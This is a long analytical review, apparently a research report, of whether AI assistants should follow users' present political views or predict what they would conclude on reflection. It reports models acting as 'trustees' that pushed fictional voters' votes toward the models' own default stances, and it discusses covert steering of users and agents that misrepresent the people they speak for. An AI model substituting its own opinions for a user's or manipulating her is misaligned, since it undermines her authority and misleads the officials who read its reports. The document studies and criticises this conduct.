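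This gives worrying power to whoever runs the filter, and Goodin's fourth ground is the riskiest. His example, taken from the philosopher Gerald Dworkin, is a driver who knows the dangers of the road but won't fasten his seat belt. Dworkin thinks the driver's plans and commitments imply that he values his health, so making him wear a belt serves his own deeper preference. This is weak paternalism, which interferes with a person's choice for his own good by appealing to aims he already has. But Dworkin only predicts that the driver's reasoning is inconsistent somewhere. The driver may just dislike seat belts more than he fears a small risk.

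An assistant can act much more safely on preferences about preferences, because the person can state them. If the user says she is tired of thinking whatever her party thinks, an assistant can discount her first reaction at her own request. Goodin also observes that people filter their own wants when they have to turn them into public demands, and this filtering gives nobody else power over them. An assistant could encourage it by asking the user how she would defend her view to a sailor who might have to fight, or to someone in Taipei. Goodin's other filters matter less in a conversation, because nobody is adding up votes. At most, if a user wanted a war because she hoped Chinese people would suffer, the assistant could decline to argue for the war on those grounds.

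The fourth premise is about people adjusting their wants to what they can get. In his essay *Sour Grapes*, in the same collection, Elster uses the example of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. A utilitarian who goes by the fox's preferences has to conclude that the fox loses nothing by going without the grapes. Elster calls this kind of adjustment adaptive preference formation. It happens without the person's knowledge, unlike a Stoic's or Buddhist's deliberate effort to want less. It also differs from wishful thinking because it changes how someone values an option, not what they believe about it.

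Elster proposes a partial test for when someone's preferences change because her available options have changed. Her preferences pass if there is no pair of options where she preferred one before the change and prefers the other after it. Losing the grapes may make the fox indifferent to them, but it shouldn't make him switch from preferring raspberries to preferring strawberries. If it does, something other than a sensible adjustment probably caused the switch.

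According to *Must Preferences Be Respected in a Democracy?*, Cass Sunstein argued from cases like these that a democratic government needn't take preferences as given if they are a response to unjust background conditions, or if a person's choices, taken together over a lifetime, harm her.

Critics can answer that every want has causes and that rich people's opinions also reflect their circumstances. They can add that looking for deformed preferences among the poor gives officials an excuse to ignore poor people in particular. Elster admits that he can't say what makes a want fully autonomous and can only list some of the ways it can fail to be.

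Nussbaum's *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options* describes Vasanti, who stayed for years in an abusive marriage and seems to have thought that abuse was painful and bad but part of a woman's lot. She eventually left, and now helps other battered women report their cases to the police. Her later view has a better claim to respect than her earlier one because she has known both situations and made the judgment herself, not because an expert prefers it. People who want to correct adaptive preferences can therefore start by giving the person more options and information, without claiming to speak for her.

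This premise matters less for Taiwan than for Vasanti, but it still has some relevance. Someone who has never had influence over foreign policy may have decided she doesn't care about it, and an assistant could ask what she would think if her answer counted.

Elster's arguments also raise questions about deliberation. He warns that people in a minority may fall into line just to escape the discomfort of disagreeing, so a consensus isn't evidence of good reasoning until someone checks how the group reached it. Deliberative polls reduce this problem by using secret questionnaires. He also suggests that people who change their minds because they learned something usually don't change back just because their situation does. The changes of opinion in Dallas mostly faded, which is some reason to doubt that the weekend revealed what participants had really thought all along, although forgetting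 may explain the fading and Elster treats reversal only as a rough guide.

### What if there is no such judgment?

The phrase "the view someone would reach" assumes that there is exactly one such view. Harsanyi's definition requires the person to have all the relevant information, and David Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) and Connie Rosati's *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) argue that this requirement may not make sense. Both papers are about what is good for a person over a whole life, but their arguments apply to opinions too.

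One problem is that a single person may be unable to hold all the information. To compare two lives properly, a person would have to know what each is like from the inside, and some lives depend on not knowing about others. Someone who remembers the outside world can't experience growing up in a closed religious community with no idea of what lies beyond it. Full information about Taiwan would include what it is like to lose a son in the Pacific and to live in Taipei under occupation. A person can read about both without knowing either at first hand.

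If the ideal observer goes through the experiences one at a time instead, the order may affect the result, since earlier experiences can change how later ones are received. Ariely's noise experiment shows this on a small scale: a meaningless number changed the prices people set because they heard it first. If the user would oppose defending Taiwan after reading about likely casualties and then about its democracy, but would favor it after reading the same two briefings in the opposite order, then the facts alone don't determine what she would conclude.

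Sugden's idea of weak dominance can save part of the notion of considered judgment. One outcome weakly dominates another if every preference ordering the person might have ranks it at least as high. This lets him say that Joe's losing trade was worse than never buying the ticket, even though Joe has no stable attitude to risk. The same test could apply to different orders of learning. Every fair way of briefing a user might lead her to prefer sending arms to doing nothing, while half lead her to prefer troops to arms and half the reverse. Her considered judgment would then include a preference for arms over nothing but no ranking of troops against arms, so an assistant that predicted one would be making it up.

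The last problem is that the ideal version of the user may be very different from her. Rosati argues that becoming fully informed would change someone's personality so much that it is unclear why she should accept the new person's verdict. Peter Railton had tried to avoid such problems by asking what the ideal self would want the actual self to want, which makes the ideal self an adviser rather than a replacement. But Sobel imagines an ideal self who sees her ordinary life much as most people would see life after severe brain damage, and concludes that her ordinary self would be better off dead. This example shows that an adviser can be too far removed from the person to be trusted.

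Rosati later suggested a helpful restriction: what an ideal self would want counts only if the actual person, thinking under ordinary good conditions, would care about it. The Pennsylvania Democrat might well trust the version of herself who had spent a weekend with balanced briefings and people who disagreed with her, but she has less reason to trust one who had lived ten thousand lives.

A still more modest standard doesn't require a hypothetical self. Sugden discusses a requirement from the philosopher David Gauthier that a person's preferences be stable under experience and reflection. By this standard, the user's opinion on Taiwan counts as considered if she has kept it after hearing good arguments against it. An assistant could test this by giving her such arguments and seeing what she says. But a stubborn person would pass too easily, so the assistant would also have to check that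 she had understood the arguments.

### Deferring to people who have deliberated

Even if the Philadelphia participants reached sound judgments, the Democrats who stayed at home didn't reach them. In *Democracy Without Shortcuts* (2020), the philosopher Cristina Lafont objects on these grounds to mini-publics, the small random samples of citizens that deliberate in events like deliberative polls. She points out that a mini-public resembles the rest of the population only at the start, because deliberation, if it works, changes the participants' opinions. A government that enacted their conclusions would ask other citizens to defer blindly to people they can't control, because of arguments they haven't heard. Lafont thinks that people govern themselves only if they can come to accept the reasons for the laws they live under, and nobody has tried to persuade the citizens who stayed at home.

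Fishkin answers that the results of a deliberative poll are advisory. He has long said that they have recommending force, which officials and voters can weigh along with everything else. A government that ignores the results still has to listen to someone, and ordinary polls often record the views of people who have barely thought about the question. Fishkin and the law professor Bruce Ackerman also proposed Deliberation Day, a national holiday on which everyone could discuss the issues before an election.

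His answer is convincing as long as the assistant gives the reasons along with the results. Revel and Pénigaud similarly compare AI summaries of public opinion to a compass, which helps people find their way without fixing a destination, and warn against using them to make binding decisions. If an assistant tells the Pennsylvania Democrat only that most people like her came to support defending Taiwan, it is asking her to defer to them. If it also tells her which arguments they heard, she can decide whether those arguments persuade her.

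### Four ways to shape a view

For an assistant, "shaping preferences" can mean giving the user reasons, choosing what to mention, steering her without her knowing, or deciding on her behalf. The two cases don't apply to all of these in the same way.

Giving reasons is the least troubling option. The assistant might argue that American support deters a Chinese attack, then give the best reply, that it might provoke one. The user keeps her authority because she can reject either argument, and she gets what she needs to reach a considered judgment. But if she asked only what Democrats think, she hasn't asked to be talked out of anything, so the case for respecting her present opinion implies that the assistant can offer the arguments but shouldn't insist on them. Reasons also stop helping her judge for herself when there are too many to assess, as in the most fact-heavy of Hackenburg's chats.

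An assistant has to choose what to mention. A short answer on Taiwan might cover casualties, deterrence, trade and the risk of nuclear war, and leave out the history of the dispute. Protecting the user's present opinion by mentioning only facts that fit it weakens her authority, since she can't exercise that authority over considerations she has never met. Trying to bring her to a considered judgment by stressing whatever moved the people in Philadelphia has the same fault as training a model to reproduce their result. A selection is fair if the assistant could explain it to her without embarrassment. It could say that it left out the history to keep the answer short, but not that it left out the casualties because they might have put her off.

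Steering someone without her awareness fails to respect her on both accounts. The assistant might put the argument it favors last because people remember the last one better, or describe an invasion in vivid detail and American deaths as a statistic. Berlin held that deceiving or manipulating people degrades them, even when it is for their own benefit, because it treats them as material with no purposes of their own. Elster says that deliberate manipulation of wants can be condemned out of hand because it harms autonomy. Covert steering also cannot produce a considered judgment, even if the user ends up agreeing with the 69%.

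A user can't see the answers an assistant withheld, and she may think she is talking to a neutral adviser. This makes Sugden's cold drink only an apparent counterexample. He was glad to have bought it even though the shop's display had influenced him, but he could see the whole cabinet and knew he was in a shop.

Deciding on someone's behalf needs the most justification because she has no part in the decision. If the assistant is filling in a user's survey from her congressman and she has never mentioned Taiwan, both cases support asking her. The assistant has no present opinion of hers to follow, and unlike Mill's bystander at the bridge, it has time to ask instead of guessing what she would conclude. Paternalism doesn't justify answering for her either. Making drivers wear seat belts at least protects them, but a false survey answer does nothing for the user and misinforms her congressman.

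The two cases differ when she has given her view and the assistant expects she would change it. Say she tells it to mark "oppose", and it has good evidence that she has overlooked an argument she would find persuasive. Burke, as her trustee, might have marked "support". But the survey is meant to record her opinion, not to make a decision about Taiwan, so the assistant should mark "oppose". Before sending the form, it can tell her about the argument and ask whether she wants to change her answer.

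## Can an assistant work out what a user would conclude on reflection?

To tell the Pennsylvania Democrat that she would probably change her mind about Taiwan, an assistant has to predict what she would think after weighing arguments she hasn't heard. A language model will produce such a prediction about anyone, but the few tests that compare these predictions with the results of real deliberation suggest that they are poor. Other experiments suggest that they drift toward opinions the model already tends to express.

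### Voting as a delegate or a trustee

Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, ran an experiment based on Burke's dispute with his voters. GPT-4o wrote biographies of 100 fictional Americans, and four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku) then voted on behalf of each one. The ballot had ten contested issues, such as immigration and the minimum wage, and five on which experts largely agree, such as vaccination and water fluoridation. Every issue appeared in two opposite wordings, so that a model's tendency to answer yes would not look like support for one side.

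As a delegate, the model predicted how the person would vote. As a trustee, it scored from 0 to 100 how good each result would be for that person in the short term and in the long term, and combined the scores:

U(yes) = α × short-term score for yes + (1 − α) × long-term score for yes

It calculated U(no) in the same way and voted for the option with the higher total. The weight α ranges from 0 (only the long term counts) to 1 (only the short term counts).

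Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model scores defending Taiwan at 40 for the Pennsylvania Democrat in the short term and 70 in the long term, and not defending it at 60 and 55. With α at 0.8, "yes" gets 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 70 = 46 and "no" gets 59, so the trustee votes no. With α at 0.2, "yes" gets 64 and "no" gets 56, so it votes yes. The trustee's vote changes when α passes about 0.43, even though nothing about her has changed.

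Fulay and colleagues also tried a version with six scores, one for each five-year period over 30 years, and added them up as Σ αᵗuₜ, with t running from 0 to 5. A higher α gives later periods more weight. At α = 1 all six periods count equally, while at α = 0.5 the last counts one thirty-second as much as the first.

On the issues with expert consensus, long-term trustee votes generally moved toward the experts' view. Averaged across the models, support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% of voters to nearly 100%. Agreement with the experts rose by 17 points for Claude Sonnet and 4 points for Claude Haiku. It fell for GPT-4o mini, whose answers on tariffs and genetically modified food depended on the wording.

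On the contested issues, the votes moved toward each model's default stance, which is how it answered when researchers asked about the policies without mentioning a voter. Agreement with the default rose from 57% to 72% for Claude Sonnet and from 63% to 83% for GPT-4o. Support for more immigration, averaged across the models, rose from 59% to 92%.

The shift was very uneven across voters. These are the shares of votes on contested issues that matched the model's default.

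| Voter profiles | As delegate | As long-term trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 19% | 62% |
| Independents | 78% | 81% |
| Democrats | 92% | 86% |
| Income under $50,000 | 54% | 76% |
| Income over $100,000 | 73% | 78% |

The gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank from 73 points to 24, but nearly all the movement was by Republicans toward the models' default positions. So although deliberation often brings the parties closer, the smaller gap is not good evidence that the models simulated reflection well.

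The experiment can't separate wisdom from bias in the trustees' answers, because the models' defaults matched the experts on almost every consensus issue. A trustee that always drifted toward its default would have seemed wise where experts agree and biased where they don't. A better test would use questions where a model's default conflicts with the experts' view.

The scores also measure how much a policy would benefit a voter, rather than what the voter would conclude on reflection. One fictional voter, Margaret, is a Republican in poor health who helps support her daughter and grandchildren. GPT-4o gave a government pension for everyone over 65 a high score because she would receive the money. When acting as her delegate, the model predicted that she would vote no because she believes in self-reliance. People do vote against their own financial interest after long thought, and a sum of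 benefits to Margaret can't show whether she would. Such a sum is even less useful for the Pennsylvania Democrat on Taiwan, where personal gains and losses are a small part of the question.

The voting rule probably also exaggerated the models' leanings, since a slight but consistent tilt in the scores can produce near-unanimous votes. Three of the four models had nearly every voter supporting universal healthcare when they acted as long-term trustees, compared with about 65% when they acted as delegates.

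All four models were already dated when the paper appeared, and no later study seems to have repeated the comparison using real voters. The lack of real voters matters more than the models' age, because nobody could ask Margaret whether the trustee had judged her views correctly.

### A prediction that explains away its own errors

Asking a user for her opinion can show whether an assistant correctly predicted her current view, but not whether it correctly predicted what she would conclude on reflection. If it predicts that a Pennsylvania Democrat would support defending Taiwan after reflection, her present opposition doesn't count against the prediction. She could test it only by reflecting on the question, and she would then no longer need the prediction.

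Even then, the result can be disputed. Reflection has no natural end, so anyone who wants to defend the prediction can say the user hasn't thought for long enough. And if she does her thinking with the assistant that made the prediction, it may talk her into the predicted view.

When a model predicts what a user would conclude on reflection, its own opinions can influence the prediction without anyone noticing. The model has to judge which arguments would convince the user, and where it has little information about the user, it will tend to choose the ones it rates highly itself. Users may never complain about the resulting mistakes, although they do complain when an assistant misreports their present opinions.

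### Deliberative polls as a check

Deliberative polls could partly test whether a model can predict what people would conclude on reflection. A researcher could give the model each participant's survey answers from before the deliberation, have it predict their answers afterward, and compare the predictions with the actual answers.

The model's predictions would need to be more accurate than two simple baselines. One assumes that nobody changes their answer, and the other adds the average change to everyone's first answer. Beating the first would show that the model can predict which way opinion moves overall, but it would have to beat the second to show that it can predict anything about how individuals differ from the average.

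Researchers have plenty of data to work with. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab has run more than 150 such polls, according to Hewitt and colleagues, and individual answers from the 2019 America in One Room event are public. Still, no published study seems to have run exactly this test, though two from September 2026 come close.

In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) used a 2017 South Korean poll on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. With each of six models, they created 498 simulated citizens based on the age, sex, province, occupation and party of real respondents, taken from the first survey's records. The simulated citizens answered the survey, read summaries of both sides' arguments, answered again, and debated in groups of six for three rounds.

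Among real participants who took a side, the share who favored resuming construction rose from 57.0% to 59.3% after the information stage and was 59.2% at the end. Among simulated participants, that share started between 29% and 89%, depending on the model. After the debate, it was between 31% and 49%, so the majority favored halting in all six models.

The debate itself may have had little effect on the simulated citizens' final positions. When each one argued alone, without seeing what the others wrote, the final shares were within nine points of those from the debates. The effect of the same argument also varied greatly depending on who it was attributed to. With GPT-6-sol, 93% of simulated citizens switched sides when the argument appeared as their own previous remark, but only 18% did when it appeared as another participant's.

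In one condition, Jang and colleagues told the models each respondent's real first answer, as the ideal test requires. The final shares came closer to the real ones, but mostly because the simulated citizens kept the side they were given. When that side differed from the one they had chosen after reading the summaries, at least 88% still ended on the side they were given. This amounts to predicting that nobody changes sides, which happened to work fairly well for the Korean totals. On Taiwan, the same prediction would have missed a 39-point shift among Pennsylvania Democrats.

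The steady Korean percentages also exclude undecided participants, who fell from 36% of the panel to 3%. Among all participants, support for resuming rose from about 37% to 57%, and support for halting rose from about 28% to 39%. Deliberation mainly helped people make up their minds, and a model that repeats people's first answers can't help those who don't have one yet.

Another of their experiments, on Korean environmental and family policy, shows models' own leanings more clearly. On six of seven questions, GPT-6-sol's groups ended with much the same views whether they had started unanimous on one side, evenly split, or unanimous on the other. When all six members of a GPT-6-luna group started out wanting to improve school curricula rather than expand childcare, all six wanted to expand childcare after three rounds of talking only to each other. GPT-6-luna also usually chose childcare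 when it wasn't playing anyone.

In *Before You Poll with LLMs*, Wali and Tayyab (2026) tested five models against America in One Room. They built 526 personas from the participants' demographic details and compared how the models' answers changed after a balanced briefing with how the real participants' answers changed. The models did worst on five statements about the other party's supporters, such as that they don't think clearly.

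| | Average change on the 0–10 scale |
|---|---|
| Real participants | −0.21 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 |

GPT-5.1's personas became more hostile where people had become less hostile. Three other models moved in the right direction, but five to seven times too far. GPT-5.1 also moved in the wrong direction on 12 of 47 policy questions. When Wali and Tayyab replaced the briefing with articles on pasta, gardening and chess, which contained no political arguments, the ratings from both GPT-5.1 and Gemini still fell by 0.75 points, more than three times the change among real people.

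The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. Real participants had a weekend of discussion and expert panels, while the personas only read. The models also weren't given the participants' first answers or their own, so each persona gave a fresh opinion instead of revising one.

Getting the final percentages right wouldn't be enough anyway, because considered judgments should also hang together. Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, scored simulated groups with the Deliberative Reason Index, which researchers developed for citizens' assemblies. For each pair of members, it compares how similar their reasons are (C) with how similar their policy rankings are (P):

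DRI = 1 − 2 × the average of |ρ(Cᵢ, Cⱼ) − ρ(Pᵢ, Pⱼ)|

where ρ is a rank correlation. Two people whose reasons correlate at 0.8 and whose rankings correlate at 0.7 score 0.8, even if they disagree about some policies. If their rankings correlate at only 0.2, they score −0.2, because sharing reasons has done little to align their conclusions.

In 1,980 simulated discussions of 12 assembly topics, the groups were as respectful as human groups and gave reasons equally well. But their scores on the index rose only slightly, and mainly on tractable questions rather than ethically contested ones. They began with about a third of the diversity of human assemblies, and their members' views moved apart during discussion, whereas people's views usually move closer together.

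These results seem to conflict with Hewitt and colleagues' finding that conversations with assistants moved opinion in broadly the same directions as deliberative polls. The difference is that Hewitt's participants were real people, who could reject a weak argument or connect a good one to something they cared about, while in the simulations a model had to generate those reactions as well as the arguments. An assistant may therefore be much better at helping the Pennsylvania Democrat reflect than at predicting what they would conclude.

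### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a future superintelligent AI should aim for whatever humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. The AI would act only where these extrapolated wishes agreed.

Yudkowsky starts with a simple case in which Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. He says that Fred's decision is for A and his "volition" is for B. For less simple cases, Yudkowsky uses three measures of how far a prediction can be trusted, which apply fairly well to the Taiwan question.

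Spread is how unpredictable the extrapolated wish is. It would be high if the Pennsylvania Democrat's conclusion depended on which briefing she read first. Muddle is self-contradiction in that wish, as when she would regret either choice. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the conclusion to her as she is now. At a short distance, she would readily agree once somebody explained it. At a medium distance, she would need long education and argument before she agreed. At a long distance, she would find the conclusion incomprehensible.

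Yudkowsky had serious reservations about extrapolating what people would want in ordinary life. He wrote that people helping a friend should not extrapolate past the point where the friend would readily agree, because they predict badly and are too fond of interfering in other people's lives for their own good. He considered the matter settled if the friend had heard the argument and still disagreed.

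He didn't apply the same rule to a superintelligence, because he thought it would need different precautions. But models that can't reproduce the results of a deliberative poll are in the friend's position. By that standard, an assistant could correct a user's mistake about Taiwan's geography and assume she would thank it, but it could not assume she would agree to a war.

Two of his precautions for the superintelligence would also suit an assistant. First, the superintelligence should be slower to act on a predicted "do this" than on a predicted "don't, you'll regret it", because steering people toward one particular future requires more confidence than keeping them out of a bad one. Second, when the extrapolation is too chaotic, it should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut down safely, rather than guess. In that situation, an assistant has the easier option of asking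 the user.

Yudkowsky called his three measures ad hoc and expected to replace them. He joked that the text would be out of date within weeks, then added that it had become outdated in two days. He thought that choosing a goal for such an AI was harder in theory than keeping the goal stable while the AI rewrote itself, but easier than designing a framework that wouldn't automatically wipe out humanity. He also called arguing about the goal a distraction.

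### Representatives that deliberate for users

Some systems already send an AI agent to deliberate in a user's place. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes one, a public website where an agent interviews its user and keeps a written memory of their views. Periodically, the agent looks through the open discussions, joins those for which it judges it has enough information, and writes an opinion on the user's behalf. Agents can also propose statements for the whole group. Each agent ranks the proposals, and a voting rule picks the statement with the broadest support.

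The agents sound more alike than their users probably are. Low and colleagues scored the similarity of opinions within each discussion, with 1 for identical texts. Opinions that agents wrote from memory averaged 0.745, while those they wrote after interviewing the user on the topic averaged 0.649. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory opened with the same four words. The interview average rests on only 33 opinions. Agents with longer memories didn't write more distinctive opinions, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes that an assistant will predict a user's reflections well once it has talked to her for long enough.

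Users can edit or withdraw anything their agent writes, and a weekly email points them to the contribution most likely to misrepresent them. Of 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion through the site's own system, only 8 had revised one. The other 83 may have been satisfied, or may never have looked, so the lack of revisions is poor evidence that they endorse the results. When a user does make a change, there is no way to tell from the edit whether the agent was wrong or the user has changed their mind, and a test of how well agents predict users' considered views would need to separate the two.

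*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on endorsement. In the study, 746 Americans helped divide an AI safety budget among four priorities in three ways: by joining a discussion with four AI agents, by sending an agent that had interviewed them, and by giving their views to a single AI that wrote the budget alone. Average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 for joining the discussion, 6.9 for being represented by an agent and 6.1 for the single AI. Participants generally agreed that their agent had represented their opinions accurately, but some felt they had lost control, and one felt that the agent had been "steamrolled".

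A user can feel well represented by an agent that represents her badly. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026) warns that helping to build an agent may lead people to trust it too much. In a demonstration of how such agents might be used, the project also planned to compare each agent's survey answers with its user's. That would test how well the agent reflects its user's current views, but not the views she would hold if she had taken part in the discussion it attended for her.

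The user also misses the part of deliberation that changes minds. In the budget study, people's own allocations changed by an average of 15.4 percentage points when they took part and 13.9 when an agent took part for them. The difference is small, and the study had no control group that answered twice with no deliberation in between, so it's unclear how much of either change is ordinary inconsistency. But if an agent accepts a compromise because its user "would have been persuaded", the user is left with a conclusion she hasn't been persuaded of.

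Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine uses predictions more modestly. As Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, participants first write their opinions. One model then drafts many possible group statements, and another predicts how each person would rank them. The system shows participants the statements that do best in this simulated election, and they rank and criticize them themselves. If a prediction is wrong, participants see a worse draft, which they can reject within minutes. Statements revised in response to the criticism won more approval than the first ones.

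An assistant could work this way with one person by asking the Pennsylvania Democrat for her own view on Taiwan, then showing her two or three conclusions she might reach, with the reasons for each, and asking what is wrong with them. It should ask for her view first, because a fluent draft of what she would think is hard to set aside once she has read it.

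## What does a balanced answer contain, and do people want one?

An assistant that can't predict what the Pennsylvania Democrat would conclude about Taiwan can still give her the facts and the strongest case for each serious position. Someone has to decide which positions are serious, which facts are settled and who judges whether the answer is fair. AI developers and the US government have published rules on these questions. In surveys, most people support balance, but they also tend to reward assistants that agree with them.

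### Three designs for handling disagreement

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) describes three designs. An Overton pluralistic model puts the whole range of reasonable answers into one reply. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of opinions that a society treats as acceptable. A steerably pluralistic model answers from whatever perspective the user asks for. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a given population does.

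An Overton pluralistic model asked about Taiwan would set out the cases for sending troops, for sending only arms and for staying out. A steerable model would argue like a pacifist or a defense hawk on request. A distributional model matched to the views Pennsylvania Democrats held before the Philadelphia weekend would back military support in about 30% of conversations, which is useful for simulating a survey but not for answering one person.

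Only the Overton design produces balanced answers by itself. A steerable model mirrors the user if the assistant picks a perspective based on her party, but it can help her think if she picks the perspective herself, especially one she doesn't share.

*Modular Pluralism* (Feng, Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that can do all three. A main language model draws on several smaller models, each trained on text from a different community. It can summarize all their comments, rely on the smaller model that fits a requested perspective, or combine their answer probabilities to match a population's answers. If a smaller model produces a caricature of its community, the caricature can end up in any of these answers.

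Ordinary assistants don't cover the range of opinion very well. Poole-Dayan and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (2025), surveyed about 1,200 Americans on whether eight models' answers represented their views. On a scale where 1 means people with every distinct viewpoint felt represented, the models averaged between 0.35 and 0.41.

### Who decides whether an answer is neutral?

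Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, argues that trying to keep an assistant neutral by training it never to change anyone's political opinions would backfire. There are good reasons to change one's mind, and the assistant would have to hide them, argue against them or lie. He cites an experiment in which talking with several models made people up to two percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden. In his view, whether that shift shows bias depends on whether good arguments caused it or the models left something out.

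Stray also rejects "just present the facts" as a standard, because an answer can mislead even if every statement in it is true. Deciding which facts matter most requires a criterion beyond the facts themselves.

Stray would let the people who disagree judge whether an answer is balanced. Researchers would show it to people on each side and ask whether it fairly includes their view, among others, rather than whether it is the answer they wanted. The best answer has the highest approval that all sides can reach together, which he calls maximum equal approval. He compares this to Wikipedia's "neutral point of view" policy, under which editors look for wording that every major side in a dispute accepts as an accurate account of its position.

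Suppose researchers test three drafts on Taiwan, with these invented results.

| Draft | Approval among people who would defend Taiwan | Approval among people who would stay out |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 35% |
| B | 55% | 55% |
| C | 70% | 64% |

Draft A is plainly one-sided. If the approval rates must be exactly equal, B wins, even though more people on both sides think C is fair. It would be more sensible to choose the draft whose least satisfied side is most satisfied. If pᵢ(a) is the share of side i that approves of answer a, that means picking the answer with the largest value of

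minᵢ pᵢ(a)

This gives C, with 64%. Exact equality would be hard to check anyway, because with 200 people on each side, chance alone could produce a gap of about nine points between two groups that approve equally.

A balanced answer also has to represent the groups that actually disagree. On Taiwan, the Chicago Council found similar majorities of Democrats and Republicans in favor of sending arms, so a developer who surveyed by party would miss the real disagreement. It is between people who would fight, people who would only send weapons and people who would do neither, and each party contains all three. Stray accepts that sides differ by issue and that researchers can realistically test only about three to five groups. He would include positions that many people hold or that have consequences for many people. Someone could exploit this rule by flooding the internet with a position to make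 it look more popular than it is.

Another difficulty is that partisans tend to see even careful, balanced news reports as biased against them. Stray thinks that on a question as bitter as whether the war in Gaza is a genocide, the best possible answer might get only 20% approval from each side. A low score would reflect the bitterness of the dispute more than the quality of the answer. Developers could still use the test to choose between drafts, since the same hostility affects all of them.

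Surveying people about every answer would be impossible, so Stray suggests training a model to predict their approval. He is optimistic because language models have been good at imitating political judgments. But there is reason for caution, because Pew's digital twins and other simulations have flattened or exaggerated groups. If a model imitated Republicans poorly, a developer who relied on it could end up with answers that actual Republicans don't approve of.

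The test also can't detect an omission that suits everyone. If a fact embarrasses both the people who would defend Taiwan and the people who wouldn't, neither side will complain if the answer omits it. Stray expects people who value accuracy to reject a sloppy answer, and they probably will when the error hurts their own side.

### If neutrality is impossible

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher et al., 2025) accepts the strongest objection to neutrality as a goal. The people who build models have opinions, the training text is uneven, and users have their own ideas of what neutral means. Even the order of arguments or the choice between "reunification" and "annexation" can favor a side. But the philosopher Joseph Raz argued that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and the paper concludes that developers should try to approximate it.

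They propose eight techniques at three levels: a single answer, a whole system, and the range of systems available to the public. For a single answer, a model can refuse, avoid the contested part, present several reasonable views, or take a position and disclose its slant. The wording of a refusal favors nobody, but it leaves the Pennsylvania Democrat with whatever she already believed. Presenting several views helps her more, but it makes the answer longer, and someone has to decide which views are reasonable.

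The public as a whole could get neutrality from assistants with different leanings, much as a city might have a conservative newspaper and a liberal one. Stray doesn't think this is enough, because it would send people into congenial bubbles and because no designer can settle the right stance in advance on every dispute in every country. He mentions research in which models gave different answers about which country Nagorno-Karabakh belongs to, depending on whether the user asked in Armenian or Azerbaijani. Variety also helps only people who consult more than one assistant.

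The objection therefore refutes the claim that an assistant is simply neutral, but some answers are still less biased than others. An answer that three opposed groups accept as fair is closer to neutral than an answer that only one of them accepts.

### When the sides are not equally right

Balance becomes misleading when it gives a settled fact and a mistake equal standing. For example, the People's Republic of China claims Taiwan but has never governed it. An assistant should state that as fact, even if many people on one side believe otherwise, and present competing views on what the United States ought to do.

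OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for its models, similarly calls for a plain answer where there is no moral ambiguity or valid opposing view. For example, if asked whether tall people should be allowed to play sports, the model should say yes without discussing "many differing perspectives". OpenAI also tells the model not to condemn people who hold an unsupported theory and not to try to persuade them out of it.

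Flat-earth theory is a harder case for Stray, because maximum equal approval seems to require an answer that flat-earthers would call fair. He thinks an assistant needn't mention their arguments to most people, since there is endless nonsense and readers have limited time. But he thinks its answer to a flat-earther should include the best arguments for a flat earth, because leaving them out would be disrespectful and the arguments for a round earth ought to be more convincing.

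Adapting an answer to the user seems acceptable as long as only the explanation changes. A flat-earther may need to hear why ships disappear hull first over the horizon, while most people don't, but both should hear that the earth is round. If the assistant dropped that conclusion to win flat-earthers' approval, it would be mirroring them.

Many disputes fall between a settled fact and a pure question of value. Estimates of casualties in a war over Taiwan vary widely, so a balanced answer should give the range and explain what the estimates depend on. It shouldn't invent a midpoint or give an outlying estimate the same prominence as one with much better evidence.

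### What developers and the US government require

OpenAI ranks its rules by how easy they are to override. Context or a user's history can change a "guideline", such as tone, without anyone asking. A "user-level" default, such as truthfulness, changes only if the user or a developer explicitly asks. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) puts objectivity at this higher level and explains that such defaults "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes".

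For the Pennsylvania Democrat, this means ChatGPT may learn from earlier conversations that she likes short answers, but it may not start arguing against military support because it has learned she is a Democrat. If she asks for the best case against it, the assistant should generally write one. Under the rule against sycophancy, the facts in an answer shouldn't depend on how she phrases the question, and the assistant shouldn't change its stance solely to agree with her. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list later updates to the *Model Spec*, most recently in August 2026, but mention no change to these rules.

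OpenAI makes a large exception for other companies that build products on its models. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer instructs the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and the model complies when a user asks about the topic. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. It has promised not to use hidden instructions to compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT, but that promise doesn't cover other companies' chatbots.

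Anthropic, which makes Claude, published *Claude's Constitution* in January 2026 to describe the values it wants its models to have. By default, Anthropic wants Claude to give balanced information on contested political questions and not to volunteer opinions. Businesses that build on Claude can change many of these defaults within limits. *Anthropic Releases New Evaluation Showing Claude's Political Even-Handedness*, from AI News, lists representing several perspectives where consensus is lacking among the behaviors Anthropic trains for. This doesn't require giving two sides to a settled fact.

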